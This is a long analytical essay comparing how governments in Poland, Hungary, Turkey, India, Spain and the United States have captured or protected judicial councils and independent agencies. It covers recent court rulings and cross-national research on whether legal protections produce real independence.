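Some of the governments' complaints about judges were fair. Turkey's top courts and its old council chose each other's members. In Poland, judges in the lowest courts, where most judges work, had seldom won seats on the council. Hungary's old council included court presidents who were in effect supervising themselves. Factions among Italy's judges show that election by colleagues can produce much the same favouritism as election by politicians. The Venice Commission warns that a council made up only of judges risks an appearance of "self-protection, self-interest and cronyism".

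A government that only wanted to end self-dealing could give every judge an equal vote, or add lay members whom it does not choose. Poland's government instead took over the election, and the favouritism continued. The Sejm-chosen council nominated Maciej Nawacki, a district judge and one of its own members, to the Supreme Administrative Court. In 2024 it nominated Jarosław Dudzicz, a district judge and former member, to the Supreme Court. OKO.press' *Nawrocki trzyma w zamrażarce 35 awansów od neo-KRS* lists both among 35 people whose appointments or promotions still await the president's decision. OKO.press is a fierce critic of the old council, but nominations that skip several levels of court need explaining even if a critic reports them.

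The argument from democratic accountability is harder to dismiss. India's solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, asked the Supreme Court why anyone should assume that an elected prime minister would not act in democracy's interest, and why "only one organ can be trusted" (The Indian Express' *Supreme Court split verdict on CEC appointment law reference plea* (2026)). Voters can remove a prime minister but have no say over who becomes chief justice. The judges who put the chief justice on the panel also gave power to their own institution.

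But the Election Commission runs the elections in which voters are supposed to hold the prime minister to account. Under the theory of the fourth branch, this conflict of interest justifies a separate institution. It is also a reason to doubt the two-vote majority on the panel, even if Modi has never misused it. An outsider accepted by both the prime minister and the opposition leader would meet the objections to both judges and ministers, though the two leaders might never agree on one.

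Another test of the claim is how much power a reform gives the government's opponents. Poland's 2017 law guaranteed each party group a candidate on the final list but let the majority control the rest. India's opposition leader has one vote, which cannot change the outcome. Hungary's two-thirds rule gave the opposition no power while Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats. Spain's rule gave the opposition real power, and no government has captured the council alone since the parties last renewed it, but the rule also led to more than five years of paralysis.

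Turkey's government also had a reasonable argument in 2017, that elections among judges had filled the courts with rival camps. The contests of 2010 and 2014 support this, though the government had backed candidates in both.

### What European standards require

European bodies agree that judges should have a strong presence on judicial councils, but not on how many seats they need. The Venice Commission's general standard, from 2010, is that a substantial part of the members, if not the majority, should be judges chosen by their peers. The Council of Europe's governments recommended that year that at least half should be. The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises those governments, had gone further in 2007, calling for a substantial majority of judges elected by other judges, with no political authority involved in choosing them, and no active politicians on the council.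 None of these standards is binding by itself, although European courts refer to them.

By this standard, Turkey's council fails, since colleagues elect none of its members. Spain's has a majority of judges, but parliament elects them. The EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, praised that majority in April 2026 and repeated the recommendation that judges should choose these members (Europa Press' *Bruselas insiste en la reforma* (2026)). PiS politicians used to defend themselves by asking why Poland could not do what Spain, an older EU member, did. Part of the answer is that Poland's law, unlike Spain's, let a bare majority choose the members alone in a second round. It also cut short the sitting members' terms. The complaint about double standards still had some force, but it has had less since October 2025, when the Venice Commission examined Spain too. In *Setting Standards on Judicial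 Councils*, Groppi, a law professor in Siena, reads the commission's opinion as confirming that a council's make-up is no longer only a domestic matter.

Of the four councils, Hungary's best met the judges' standard. Its members were judges, nearly all elected by other judges. It was also one of the weakest because its powers had been moved elsewhere, which standards on membership do not prevent. The Venice Commission also recommends that a council have decisive influence over judges' careers, but Hungary's reform got around this while leaving the membership almost beyond criticism.

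The Commission also suggested in 2002 that politicisation can be avoided if parliament only confirms members whom judges have chosen. Poland's coalition did something close to this for 13 seats in 2026. PiS complained that this reduced the Sejm to a "notary".

### Why undoing a takeover is so hard

When a new majority inherits a captured council, the council's members have fixed terms and legal protection from dismissal. To remove them early, the new majority has to pass a law ending their terms, as the old majority did. If it leaves them in place, the takeover lasts for years after voters have rejected the party behind it. The new government can argue that those appointments were unlawful and so deserve no protection, but the next government can make the same argument about the appointments this one makes.

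Poland has to deal with the council's decisions as well as its members. Around 3,000 judges, some 30% of the judiciary, were appointed or promoted through the council that operated from 2018 to 2026. The Sejm has voted 231 to 200 to void the council's nominations, except those of trainee judges, and rerun the competitions. Promoted judges would return to their previous posts (UA.News' *Polish Sejm approves law on judges' status*). President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supports, proposed a bill that would instead confirm the appointments, restrict review of them, and penalize those who challenge them. The coalition's 231 votes are well short of the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto.

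In February 2026 the Venice Commission broadly supported the aims of the government's bill and called the scale of the problem "unprecedented", but found several shortcomings (Polskie Radio (2026)). In June it advised against the president's bill. Itziar Gómez Fernández, a member of the Commission, explains its position in *Restaurar el Estado de derecho y preservar el pluralismo*, a blog post for Spain's centre for constitutional studies (CEPC). In the Commission's view, nomination by a flawed council neither proves that a judge lacks independence nor puts the appointment beyond review. Poland therefore needs to assess these judges with legal safeguards, rather than automatically remove or approve them all. People who want a final judgment reopened should have to act within a deadline and show that the judge's irregular appointment substantially affected their case.

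This principle is sound but slow to apply. A body that decided ten cases every working day would need well over a year to review 3,000 judges, before any appeals. In the meantime, litigants cannot be sure which judgments will stand. Automatic removal would be quicker, but it would punish junior judges who applied for the only promotions on offer along with people who helped design the system.

Hungary's new government has the two-thirds majority that Tusk lacks, so it can change the constitution and fill posts alone. In July it forced out President Tamás Sulyok and removed Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor who headed the Constitutional Court. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, called this perilous but necessary. Parliament then elected a new constitutional judge two days after his name became public, in a vote that Fidesz boycotted. Amnesty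 International's Hungarian branch said Magyar was using the "same procedures" as Orbán, with one party deciding without consultation (Ziarul de Gardă, *Ungaria a înființat un birou care să recupereze fondurile delapidate*, 2026).

The government's defenders can reply that nobody doubted its candidates' suitability. Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) agreed about the next five judges but noted that the rules for choosing them had not changed. The defence therefore doesn't extend to judges a later majority might pick. The new public media board shows a partial attempt to change the rules. The governing parties and the opposition nominate three members each, and media organisations nominate three more. But parliament has to elect the media organisations' candidates one by one, and they serve only two years, less than the party nominees, according to Portfolio's *Valódi függetlenséget ígér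 a Tisza-kormány a közjogi intézményeknek* (2026).

Outside pressure may also be weaker this time. The EU used money to make Orbán strengthen the judicial council. *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way*, an opinion piece from the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, criticizes the EU for preparing to pay Hungary up to €17 billion in the same month that Hungary amended its constitution without waiting for the Venice Commission opinion its own president had requested.

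A restoration differs from a takeover mainly in the rules it leaves in place. Hungary's shorter, non-renewable six-year terms for court leaders apply only to future appointees, so they will also bind Tisza's own choices. Poland's coalition let its opponents' council serve out its term, which meant more than two years of contested appointments. It then gave judges most of its own power to choose the next council. Neither government has yet written a rule that would stop a large hostile majority from taking over again.

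### The five methods compared

In the table, the time taken is the time until the new arrangement was in force, except for Spain, where it is the length of the delay.

| Country and method | Legal form | Time taken | What slowed or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: parliament replaces judges as the voters | Ordinary law | 8 months from the first bill's passage to the new members | A presidential veto of the first bill; European rulings came later and left the council in place |
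| India: a minister replaces the chief justice on the selection panel | Ordinary law | 10 months from the court's judgment to the act | Nothing before it passed; litigation since has not suspended it |
| Turkey: enlargement, new staff, then a smaller council | Two constitutional referendums, with a law in between | About 7 years | Elections among judges, and a Constitutional Court ruling that did not undo the staff changes |
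| Hungary: a new office takes over the council's powers | Laws requiring two-thirds of parliament | About 1 month from the main law's passage | Little at first; frozen EU money forced changes 11 years later |
| Spain: one party withholds the votes for a renewal | None needed | 5½ years | A ban on senior appointments by the expired council, then mediation by the European Commission |

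## Can party quotas and protection from dismissal keep a regulator independent?

For more than a century, the US Congress relied on two rules to stop presidents from filling regulatory agencies with their own people. One limits how many seats a party may hold, and the other limits the grounds on which members can be dismissed. *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism* (2015), an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, describes both as standard features of independent agencies since the 1880s.

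The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is typical. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the 1914 act that created the FTC, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

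Party quotas aren't strictly mixed appointment, because the president nominates every member. But presidents usually filled the other party's seats with people its Senate leaders recommended, so in practice the opposition chose some of the members. Those members could rarely outvote the president's, but they could read the commission's files, question its staff and publish dissents, so the president's opponents at least knew what the agency was doing.

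### Do party quotas change who gets appointed?

A president can evade a partisan-balance rule by choosing members of the other party who share his views, as when a Democrat appoints liberal Republicans. In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) tested whether presidents do this, using campaign donations to estimate appointees' ideology. They found that appointees from the other party had become more likely to share that party's views than the president's. They think this is because voters and politicians have sorted themselves into parties by ideology, leaving few liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats to appoint. They argue that polarisation has therefore made commissions with party quotas more ideologically mixed.

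Donations show whom an appointee resembles, but not exactly how he or she will vote, and they can't be used to classify someone who never gave money. But the finding fits Devins and Lewis's evidence that the opposition's seats went to its loyalists. It also means that much of the rule's effect comes from polarisation and could fade if the parties became less uniform.

A quota also only limits how many seats one party can hold. It doesn't oblige the president to fill the rest, so a president can appoint three members of their own party to a five-member commission and leave the other two seats empty. In November 2026 a Senate committee approved a third Republican for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, without a Democratic nominee to pair with her. Democrats boycotted the meeting. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, replied that nothing requires nominations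 in pairs, according to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*. He was right that the law doesn't require pairing, which was a custom that depended on presidents and senators of both parties keeping to it.

### Six seats and four votes

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the laws on campaign money, adds a voting rule to its party cap. No party may hold more than three of the six seats, and the commission needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a fine. When each party holds three seats, either step requires at least one commissioner to side with the other party. This stops either party from using the law against its rivals, but it also lets either party block action against its own side.

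The FEC has lacked the four members it needs for a quorum since May 2025. President Donald Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner early that year, and three Republicans left during the year. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reported in October that only two seats were filled and that the backlog of enforcement cases had grown from 154 to 307 in a year. In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has resolved none since. The empty seats therefore stopped the FEC from working. The four-vote rule alone had not, although some of those 180 cases may have ended without any action.

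The commission can't give advice either. A Republican congresswoman asked whether she could spend campaign money on childcare while she voted, and got no ruling. Two other members of Congress asked for help keeping AI chatbots from misinforming voters. Commissioner Shana Broussard answered them as an individual, because without a quorum she could not speak for the agency.

This paralysis benefits anyone the FEC might investigate, including the president. In September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter enforcement, filed a complaint alleging that Trump illegally controls MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Republican candidates. The FEC cannot act on the complaint, whatever its merits. Adav Noti, a former senior FEC lawyer who runs the group, told CBS that campaigns were pushing the limits more than usual.

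Republicans have blamed Democrats for the delay in filling the seats. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a letter from former commissioners warning that Democrats could hold up the president's nominees "indefinitely". On 1 December a Senate committee advanced two nominees on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). If the full Senate confirms both, the FEC will have exactly four members, two from each party, and any one of them will be able to block a decision that needs four votes.

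### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

Removal protection survived its first major test in a case about the firing of a partisan commissioner. William Humphrey, a Republican on the FTC, loudly admired President Herbert Hoover. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) quotes him calling his own commission a "bureaucracy gone insane". Franklin Roosevelt, Hoover's Democratic successor, asked Humphrey to resign and then fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his lost pay.

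In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The Court now said the FTC was different because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. The justices reasoned that officials can't be expected to stay independent of someone who can fire them at will. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

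In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats left on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct but said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The previous chair had already resigned, as is customary, leaving two members from each party. Trump's nominee for her seat was waiting for the Senate, so he would soon have had a three-to-two majority even under the old rules. The firings left the commission with no opposition members to see its files or dissent.

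Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC plainly exercises executive power, since it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them under some 80 statutes. He concluded that the president must therefore be able to remove its members at will. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor* and struck down the FTC's removal protection, but left the commission and its party quota in place.

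### Must an overseer answer to an elected executive?

Roberts starts from the text of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He argues that those who use that power are the president's assistants, and that a president can't fairly answer for people he can't remove. Madison's remarks to Congress in 1789 support the majority, since he said that officials should depend on the president, and the president on the community. This is compatible with his wish for each department of government to have a will of its own, because he was separating the branches, not the offices within one branch.

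The democratic part of the argument is that voters need to know whom to blame. If five commissioners with long terms make a bad rule, no elected official is clearly responsible. Roberts adds that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, since Congress gains influence over it. He supports this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who joined the dissent. He also sees no natural limit to the other side's view, and asks why Congress could not protect the environment agency or most of the Justice Department if it may protect the FTC.

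Justice Sonia Sotomayor replies in her dissent that the Constitution lets Congress create offices but doesn't mention a general power to dismiss officials. Alexander Hamilton, whom the majority quotes at length, wrote in *The Federalist 77* that removing an official would need the Senate's consent. More than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies like the FTC. Sotomayor agrees that accountability matters, but she thinks continuity and impartiality matter too, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance them. She also points out that presidents already had a good deal of control over the FTC. They chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss members who neglected their duties, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next.

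The accountability argument is strong for an agency like the FTC, which regulates companies. People who dislike its rules can't vote out a commissioner, so it is fair to ask who should answer to them for those rules. But a presidential election is a crude way to judge one agency among hundreds, and a second-term president can't run again. The argument is much weaker for a body that oversees the president or the elections themselves. Voters can't hold a president to account for breaking campaign law if the president can dismiss the officials who would find out. India's government made a similar argument for controlling the Election Commission, and it has the same weakness. The majority's rule doesn't make this distinction, because it depends on whether an agency exercises executive power, not on whom the agency restrains.

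Sotomayor's most useful point for the design of councils is that the other safeguards depended on removal protection. A president who can dismiss members at will can fire everyone from the other party without violating a party quota. Long terms then last only as long as the president likes, and enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, also worried about the result. Congress gave these agencies power to make rules and judge cases partly because it thought they were independent, and the president now controls all of that power. Congress can hardly take it back, since the president would veto the attempt. Gorsuch wants the courts to return rule-making to Congress and trials to judges, which would leave less power for a president to control. That could work for private companies' disputes with a regulator, but it wouldn't provide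 anyone to oversee the president.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court temporarily stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook from the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump demanded her resignation on social media within half an hour and dismissed her five days later. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

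In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected both sides' definitions of cause for dismissal. The government said that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook said that only poor performance in office or ineligibility counted, which ruled out anything she did before joining the board. Roberts, writing for five justices, set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A court should ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or is an excuse to replace her with someone more agreeable. Before deciding, the president must also tell the governor what the evidence is and give her a deadline and a way to reply.

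The ruling protects governors from dismissal over policy, but a president can still search their past for other grounds. Cook denies any fraud. Her lawyers say the second document was an isolated slip, because an earlier application to the same lender had called that property a vacation home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026). They have also cited reports that four members of Trump's cabinet filed similar mortgage papers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). If many officials have such papers, a president can choose which of them to accuse.

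The Court said that Trump could try again to remove Cook, and in August the White House gave her three weeks to answer the same allegations. In its letter, the White House argued that they bear directly on her duties because a central banker needs to be careful and honest about money (CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026)). This argument closely follows the Court's own test.

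#### How good is the historical argument?

Roberts relies mainly on history to explain why Congress may protect a central banker from dismissal but not a trade commissioner. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were largely free of presidential control, and the founders feared that even the suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a bank's credit. The Federal Reserve, he writes, continues that tradition.

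The Second Bank differed from the Federal Reserve in who appointed its directors, which weakens the comparison. Private stockholders chose 20 of the bank's 25 directors, and the president appointed the other five and could remove them. The bank's independence therefore came from the stockholders' majority rather than from job security for the president's appointees. At the Federal Reserve, the president appoints all seven governors. The history supports a central bank outside presidential control more clearly than it supports protecting the people a president appoints to it. Justice Clarence Thomas also objected in dissent that the early banks, unlike the Board of Governors, had no governmental power and did not regulate other banks.

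An executive who cannot remove most of a body's members may also try to end the body itself. Andrew Jackson could remove only five of the Second Bank's directors, so in 1832 he vetoed the bill to extend its charter.

A better reason for the exception is that presidents facing an election want low interest rates, and the inflation that follows may arrive only after the vote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that even temporary doubt about the bank's independence could disturb the world economy. But this reasoning extends beyond central banks, because a president has at least as strong an interest in how officials enforce election law. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority answered only with the history.

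The exception is still more secure than the 5–4 vote makes it look. Kavanaugh noted that only Thomas thought the Constitution forbade protecting the governors from dismissal, and the government had not challenged that protection. But the majority suggested that Congress might not be able to give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. Congress therefore can't count on protecting a new regulator, such as one for AI, by placing it there.

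### A committee with two routes to a seat

The Federal Open Market Committee makes the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and its members are appointed in different ways. The seven governors hold seven of its 12 votes, and the presidents of the regional reserve banks hold five. New York's president always votes, and the other 11 take turns in the remaining four seats.

The reserve bank presidents on the committee are chosen differently. Each reserve bank has nine directors. The commercial banks in its region elect six of them, three to represent the banks and three to represent the public, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three. Since 2010, the three directors who represent the banks have had no vote in choosing the reserve bank's president, which reduces the risk of capture by the industry. The other six directors choose the president, with the Board of Governors' approval.

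One governor's term ends every two years, so a president who started with no allies on the board would need about seven years to fill a fourth seat if nobody left early. Those four governors would control the board but have only a third of the votes on interest rates, so they would need at least three of the other eight voters. If each of the eight independently had a 0.3 probability of siding with them, their chance of getting those three votes would be about 0.45, by the formula used earlier. The second route therefore matters, and the earlier voting evidence suggests that the two groups differ.

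But the two routes aren't fully separate. The Board of Governors can reject or remove a reserve bank's president. The presidents' five-year terms all end together, next in early 2031, so a board majority at that time could reject them all. The Venice Commission found the same fault in Poland's plan for joint terms. The board's power over the presidents is also why the Cook case concerns more than one seat. According to Jefferson Public Radio, there was little doubt that if Trump succeeded in removing her, he would try to remove others until he had named a majority of the board.

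### Commissions since the ruling

Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump had already fired Democratic members of several other agencies, including the one that handles discrimination at work. The Court refused to reinstate agency heads while they sued, with Cook the only exception. The Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, is one of the closest things to mixed appointment in the federal government, because by law the parties' leaders in Congress recommend candidates for its four seats. Days after the *Slaughter* ruling, Trump fired its two Democrats and one Republican resigned. The other Republican had left in April, so the commission had no members. A White House official told Scripps News, in *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*, that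 the ruling gave the president the right to fire commissioners.

| Commission | Seats | Most from one party | Members in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 3 | 2 (June 2026) |
| Federal Election Commission | 6 | 3 | 2 (October 2026) |
| Election Assistance Commission | 4 | 2 | 0 (July 2026) |
| Federal Communications Commission | 5 | 3 | 3, with a nominee awaiting a Senate vote (November 2026) |

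All four comply with their party quotas. The effect of an empty seat depends on the voting rule. The FEC can't act with two members, whereas the FTC can. In September 2025, six months after the dismissals, an FTC without Democrats won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in a case begun in 2023. A president can therefore stop an agency that requires a fixed number of votes by leaving it without a quorum, but can use an agency with empty seats only if its rules let the remaining members act.

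The Court may strike down the quotas next. *Slaughter* didn't rule on them, but Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with officials he cannot work with. A lawyer could argue that a rule against appointing a fourth Republican does something similar. The protection of less senior officials is also uncertain. *A President Unbound*, a critique in the California Law Review, notes that in 1988 the Court let Congress protect an independent counsel who investigated high officials, including the president. The *Slaughter* majority did not say whether Congress could still do that.

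Roberts left Congress free to set up independent bodies that help it with its own work, for instance by investigating and reporting. Such a body could protect its members from dismissal, but it could not issue a binding rule or take a company to court. Some proposals would instead give oversight of AI to a private board whose members the president could not dismiss.

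## Across many countries, do formal protections predict real independence?

The American cases suggest that long terms and party quotas give members little protection once a president can dismiss them at will. But one country's experience can't show how well legal protections usually work. Researchers have therefore scored many countries for both legal and actual independence and tested whether the first predicts the second. Most of these studies are about courts.

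In *Explaining de facto judicial independence*, Hayo and Voigt (2003) used scores of legal and actual independence for the highest courts of about 80 countries. The legal score combined 12 items, such as how judges are appointed and removed, how long they serve and whether the law protects their pay. The actual score used eight items, mostly from the courts' records since 1960. These included how long judges had actually served, how many had lost their posts, whether their pay had kept up with inflation and how often other branches had failed to carry out rulings.

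The correlation between the two scores was 0.22, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The law therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation (0.22 squared).

Legal protections looked more important once Hayo and Voigt allowed for national income and public confidence in the legal system. Among 46 countries, moving from the lowest possible score for legal protections to the highest was associated with a 0.55 rise in actual independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Income and public confidence were still stronger predictors. In a smaller sample of 30 countries, presidential systems scored 0.24 lower than parliamentary ones.

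These estimates are fragile. The study started with 18 possible explanations and covered 46 countries, only three of them in Africa. The model fitted Russia and the Czech Republic so badly that they had to be treated as special cases. Public confidence may be a result of independent courts as well as a cause.

### What counts as actual independence?

Nobody can observe pressure on judges directly, so every study relies on a substitute.

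| Measure of actual independence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Dismissals, pay and length of service | Obedient judges also keep their jobs and their pay |
| Experts' ratings | Experts may be rating a country's reputation |
| The public's perceptions | Most people know the courts mainly from the news |
| Judges' own answers | Judges may not admit, or notice, that they give way |
| Turnover of agency heads | A compliant head may stay for decades |

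The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) runs the largest survey of judges. Its fifth round (ENCJ, 2025) collected answers from 19,136 judges in 30 countries, who generally rated their own independence highly. Judges in the same country gave very similar answers whatever their personal and professional characteristics, so the answers seem to reflect something about the country. That could be a shared professional culture as much as shared freedom from pressure.

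Scores for legal and actual independence measure different things. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* confirmed that legal independence has no systematic relationship with economic growth, whereas actual independence appears to help it.

### Following courts over time

*The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence* (Hayo and Voigt, 2018), by the same two economists, covers 49 countries from 1955 to 2015 and 87 from 1975. Following countries over time makes it possible to check whether courts become more independent after the law changes, which a comparison at one moment can't show. The economists scored legal protections from the text of each constitution. For actual independence, they used an index that combines eight existing measures and estimates the missing years statistically.

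Stronger legal protection went with more independence in practice, but the effect was small. When the legal score was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between countries, actual independence was about 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. (The paper reports this as 0.06 standard deviations, but its figures imply about 0.19.) The effect almost disappeared when the authors accounted for how closely each year's score resembles the previous year's.

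Countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, accounted for most of the link. The evidence for OECD members is unclear. The paper's text reports no significant relationship among them in the longer period, but its results table shows a significant positive one. There was no significant relationship in the shorter period.

Hayo and Voigt found little sign that changes in actual independence preceded changes in the law, which gives some support to the idea that law shapes practice. In the short run, however, stronger legal protection tended to be followed by a slight fall in actual independence.

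Within the European Union, citizens see their courts as less independent in member states that have more of the laws normally thought to protect judges. Differences in politics and legal tradition don't explain this, but trust may. Countries where people generally trust each other tend to have more independent courts and fewer formal protections, perhaps because nobody has felt the need to write them down.

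In *Judicial Independence*, Hayo and Voigt (2021) use a later panel covering 1950 to 2018 and report that judges very often have less independence than the law provides. The gap tends to be smaller in countries with more democracy, a freer press and more *veto players* (institutions or parties whose consent a government needs to change policy), and larger in countries with more corruption. How often judges fall short of their legal independence depends partly on how the researcher scales the two scores. In the 2018 data, the average was 0.27 for legal independence and 0.57 for actual independence, which taken literally would mean that most courts were more independent than their constitutions provided for. The factors associated with a wider or narrower gap are therefore more informative than its size.

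### Which protections matter?

An average over many legal rules can hide the effect of the few that work. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, argued that protections depend on each other, so researchers should study them in combination. They found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges increased independence in practice, and that these rules worked together. Other protections, such as a constitutional promise of independence, made no detectable difference.

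The American dismissals show why selection rules need removal protection. Removal protection likewise does little good if one party chose everybody who has it.

The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries where other institutions could check the executive. This may be because courts under authoritarian rule have the most room to improve, and because institutions outside the executive can impose consequences for ignoring the rules. The finding is hard to reconcile with the view that legal protections matter only in countries that already respect them.

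### Do judicial councils make courts more independent?

The evidence that creating a judicial council improves courts is weak. In *Guarding the Guardians*, Garoupa and Ginsburg found little relationship between a council's design and the quality of the judiciary. *Failed Expectations* concluded, slightly more favourably, that councils can improve judicial systems that already work quite well but rarely transform the others.

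More recent research distinguishes councils by who controls them and what they can do. A 2023 index of judicial self-governance by Katarína Šipulová and colleagues showed that whether a country has a council is a poor guide to how much power its judges have. Vallbé used a simpler classification in *Institutions of Independence?* (2026), which covers 47 countries, nearly all European, from 1945 to 2025. He gave each country one score for who controls its council, from the justice ministry up to a majority of judges, and another for the council's power over judges' careers. He compared these scores with experts' ratings of how far governments comply with court rulings.

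Considered separately, control of the council had no significant relationship with compliance, and stronger council powers were associated with lower compliance. When Vallbé considered control and powers together, more power was associated with lower compliance where politicians dominated the council, but with higher compliance where judges held a majority. Press freedom and fair elections were also strong predictors of compliance.

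This helps explain why earlier studies found so little, since an average over all councils combines those that protect judges with those that governments use to control them. It also supports the earlier point that strong powers make a council more worth capturing. But compliance doesn't prove independence, because a government that has filled the courts with loyal judges can obey every ruling. Vallbé notes that some dictatorships score quite well for this reason. His result also doesn't show that judge-controlled councils are free of cronyism, which was the problem in Slovakia and Georgia.

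### Has anyone tested mixed appointment itself?

No study here isolates the effect of filling one council's seats in several ways. Melton and Ginsburg come closest. They count judicial selection as protected if it involves a judicial council or at least two separate actors. A president who nominates a judge and a senate that confirms the choice count as two actors, so the category combines cases where separate actors jointly choose one person with councils of many kinds, including any that a single party controls.

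The constitutional score in the 2018 study covers appointment even less. Only two of its items concern who chooses judges, and both are about the judiciary's role in choosing the chief justice.

Vallbé places councils under mixed control third on a four-level scale, between control by politicians and a majority of judges, and estimates a single effect for moving up the scale. That method assumes mixed councils fall between the other two types, so it can't show whether they do better or worse than both. He also records who has the formal right to appoint but not their party, so a council with three appointers from one party is coded the same as a council with three appointers from rival parties.

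The studies therefore don't show whether mixed appointment makes a council more independent. But they give some reason to combine divided selection with protection from dismissal, and to be wary of giving strong powers to a council that politicians control.

### Central banks, regulators and broadcasters

Central banks are a useful comparison because their leaders' departures are easy to count. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published an index of central banks' legal independence that spanned 72 countries and four decades. It covered the governor's appointment, term and dismissal, the bank's goals, its control of policy, and the limits on its lending to the government. They also calculated how often governors changed.

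Greater legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, high inflation was more closely linked to frequent changes of governor. This suggests that written protections meant less there, although governors can also lose their jobs because of high inflation. The three authors recognised that low turnover might simply mean that a governor did what the government wanted.

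Studies of regulators and broadcasters find a clearer link between law and practice. In 2010, Chris Hanretty compared 36 public broadcasters and found that those with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, as were those in larger news markets. In 2013, he and Christel Koop reported a similar result for regulatory agencies in Western Europe, based on the appointment of their chief executives. The rule of law and the number of veto players also mattered.

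But Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik, who examined hundreds of senior appointments at Western European regulators, reported in 2016 that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get posts at agencies with greater legal independence. A government that can't give an agency orders has more reason to put an ally in charge, so legal independence may protect the agency from the next government while encouraging the present one to appoint allies. Most of these studies look at the heads of organisations, and the results may not apply to a board that decides by vote.

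### Why is it so hard to establish causes?

A country's circumstances affect whether it adopts formal protections, and this can bias comparisons in either direction. Garoupa and Ginsburg point out that France, Italy, Spain and Portugal set up their councils after periods of undemocratic rule, and that the World Bank and other donors later made councils part of their standard package of judicial reforms. If countries with troubled courts are the most likely to create councils, a simple comparison will make councils look less useful than they are. But a government that already intends to leave judges alone gives up little by passing a law that says so, and researchers can then mistake the government's restraint for an effect of the law.

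Vallbé measured each council's design before the compliance it was meant to explain, and found no evidence that past compliance predicted later changes in design. These are partial checks for reverse causation, and he still describes his results as associations.

Expert ratings cause a different problem, because an expert who reads that a government has taken over a judicial council may lower the country's score before any judge has decided a case differently. The legal change and the score would then be correlated even if the courts behaved exactly as before.

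Some recent studies try to estimate what would have happened without a reform. They build a "synthetic" version of the country, a weighted average of other countries that followed the same path before the reform, and treat any later gap between the two as the reform's effect. *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization* (2025) does this for Venezuela's 1999 constitution, and *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence* (2024) for Türkiye's constitutional referendum.

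The method depends on finding convincing substitutes for the country that reformed. For purges of judges, synthetic Türkiye is 76% West Bank, 20% Italy and 4% Mauritania. For judges' accountability, it is 93% Israel. A close match before the reform doesn't guarantee that Türkiye would have continued to resemble these places without it. The Venezuelan comparison draws on more countries, with 20 contributing to one measure. Even a perfect match would show only the effect of the whole reform. Venezuela replaced its entire constitution, and Türkiye changed both the size of its judicial council and who filled the seats, so neither study can isolate the effect of appointment.

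### Do parties protect councils because they expect to lose?

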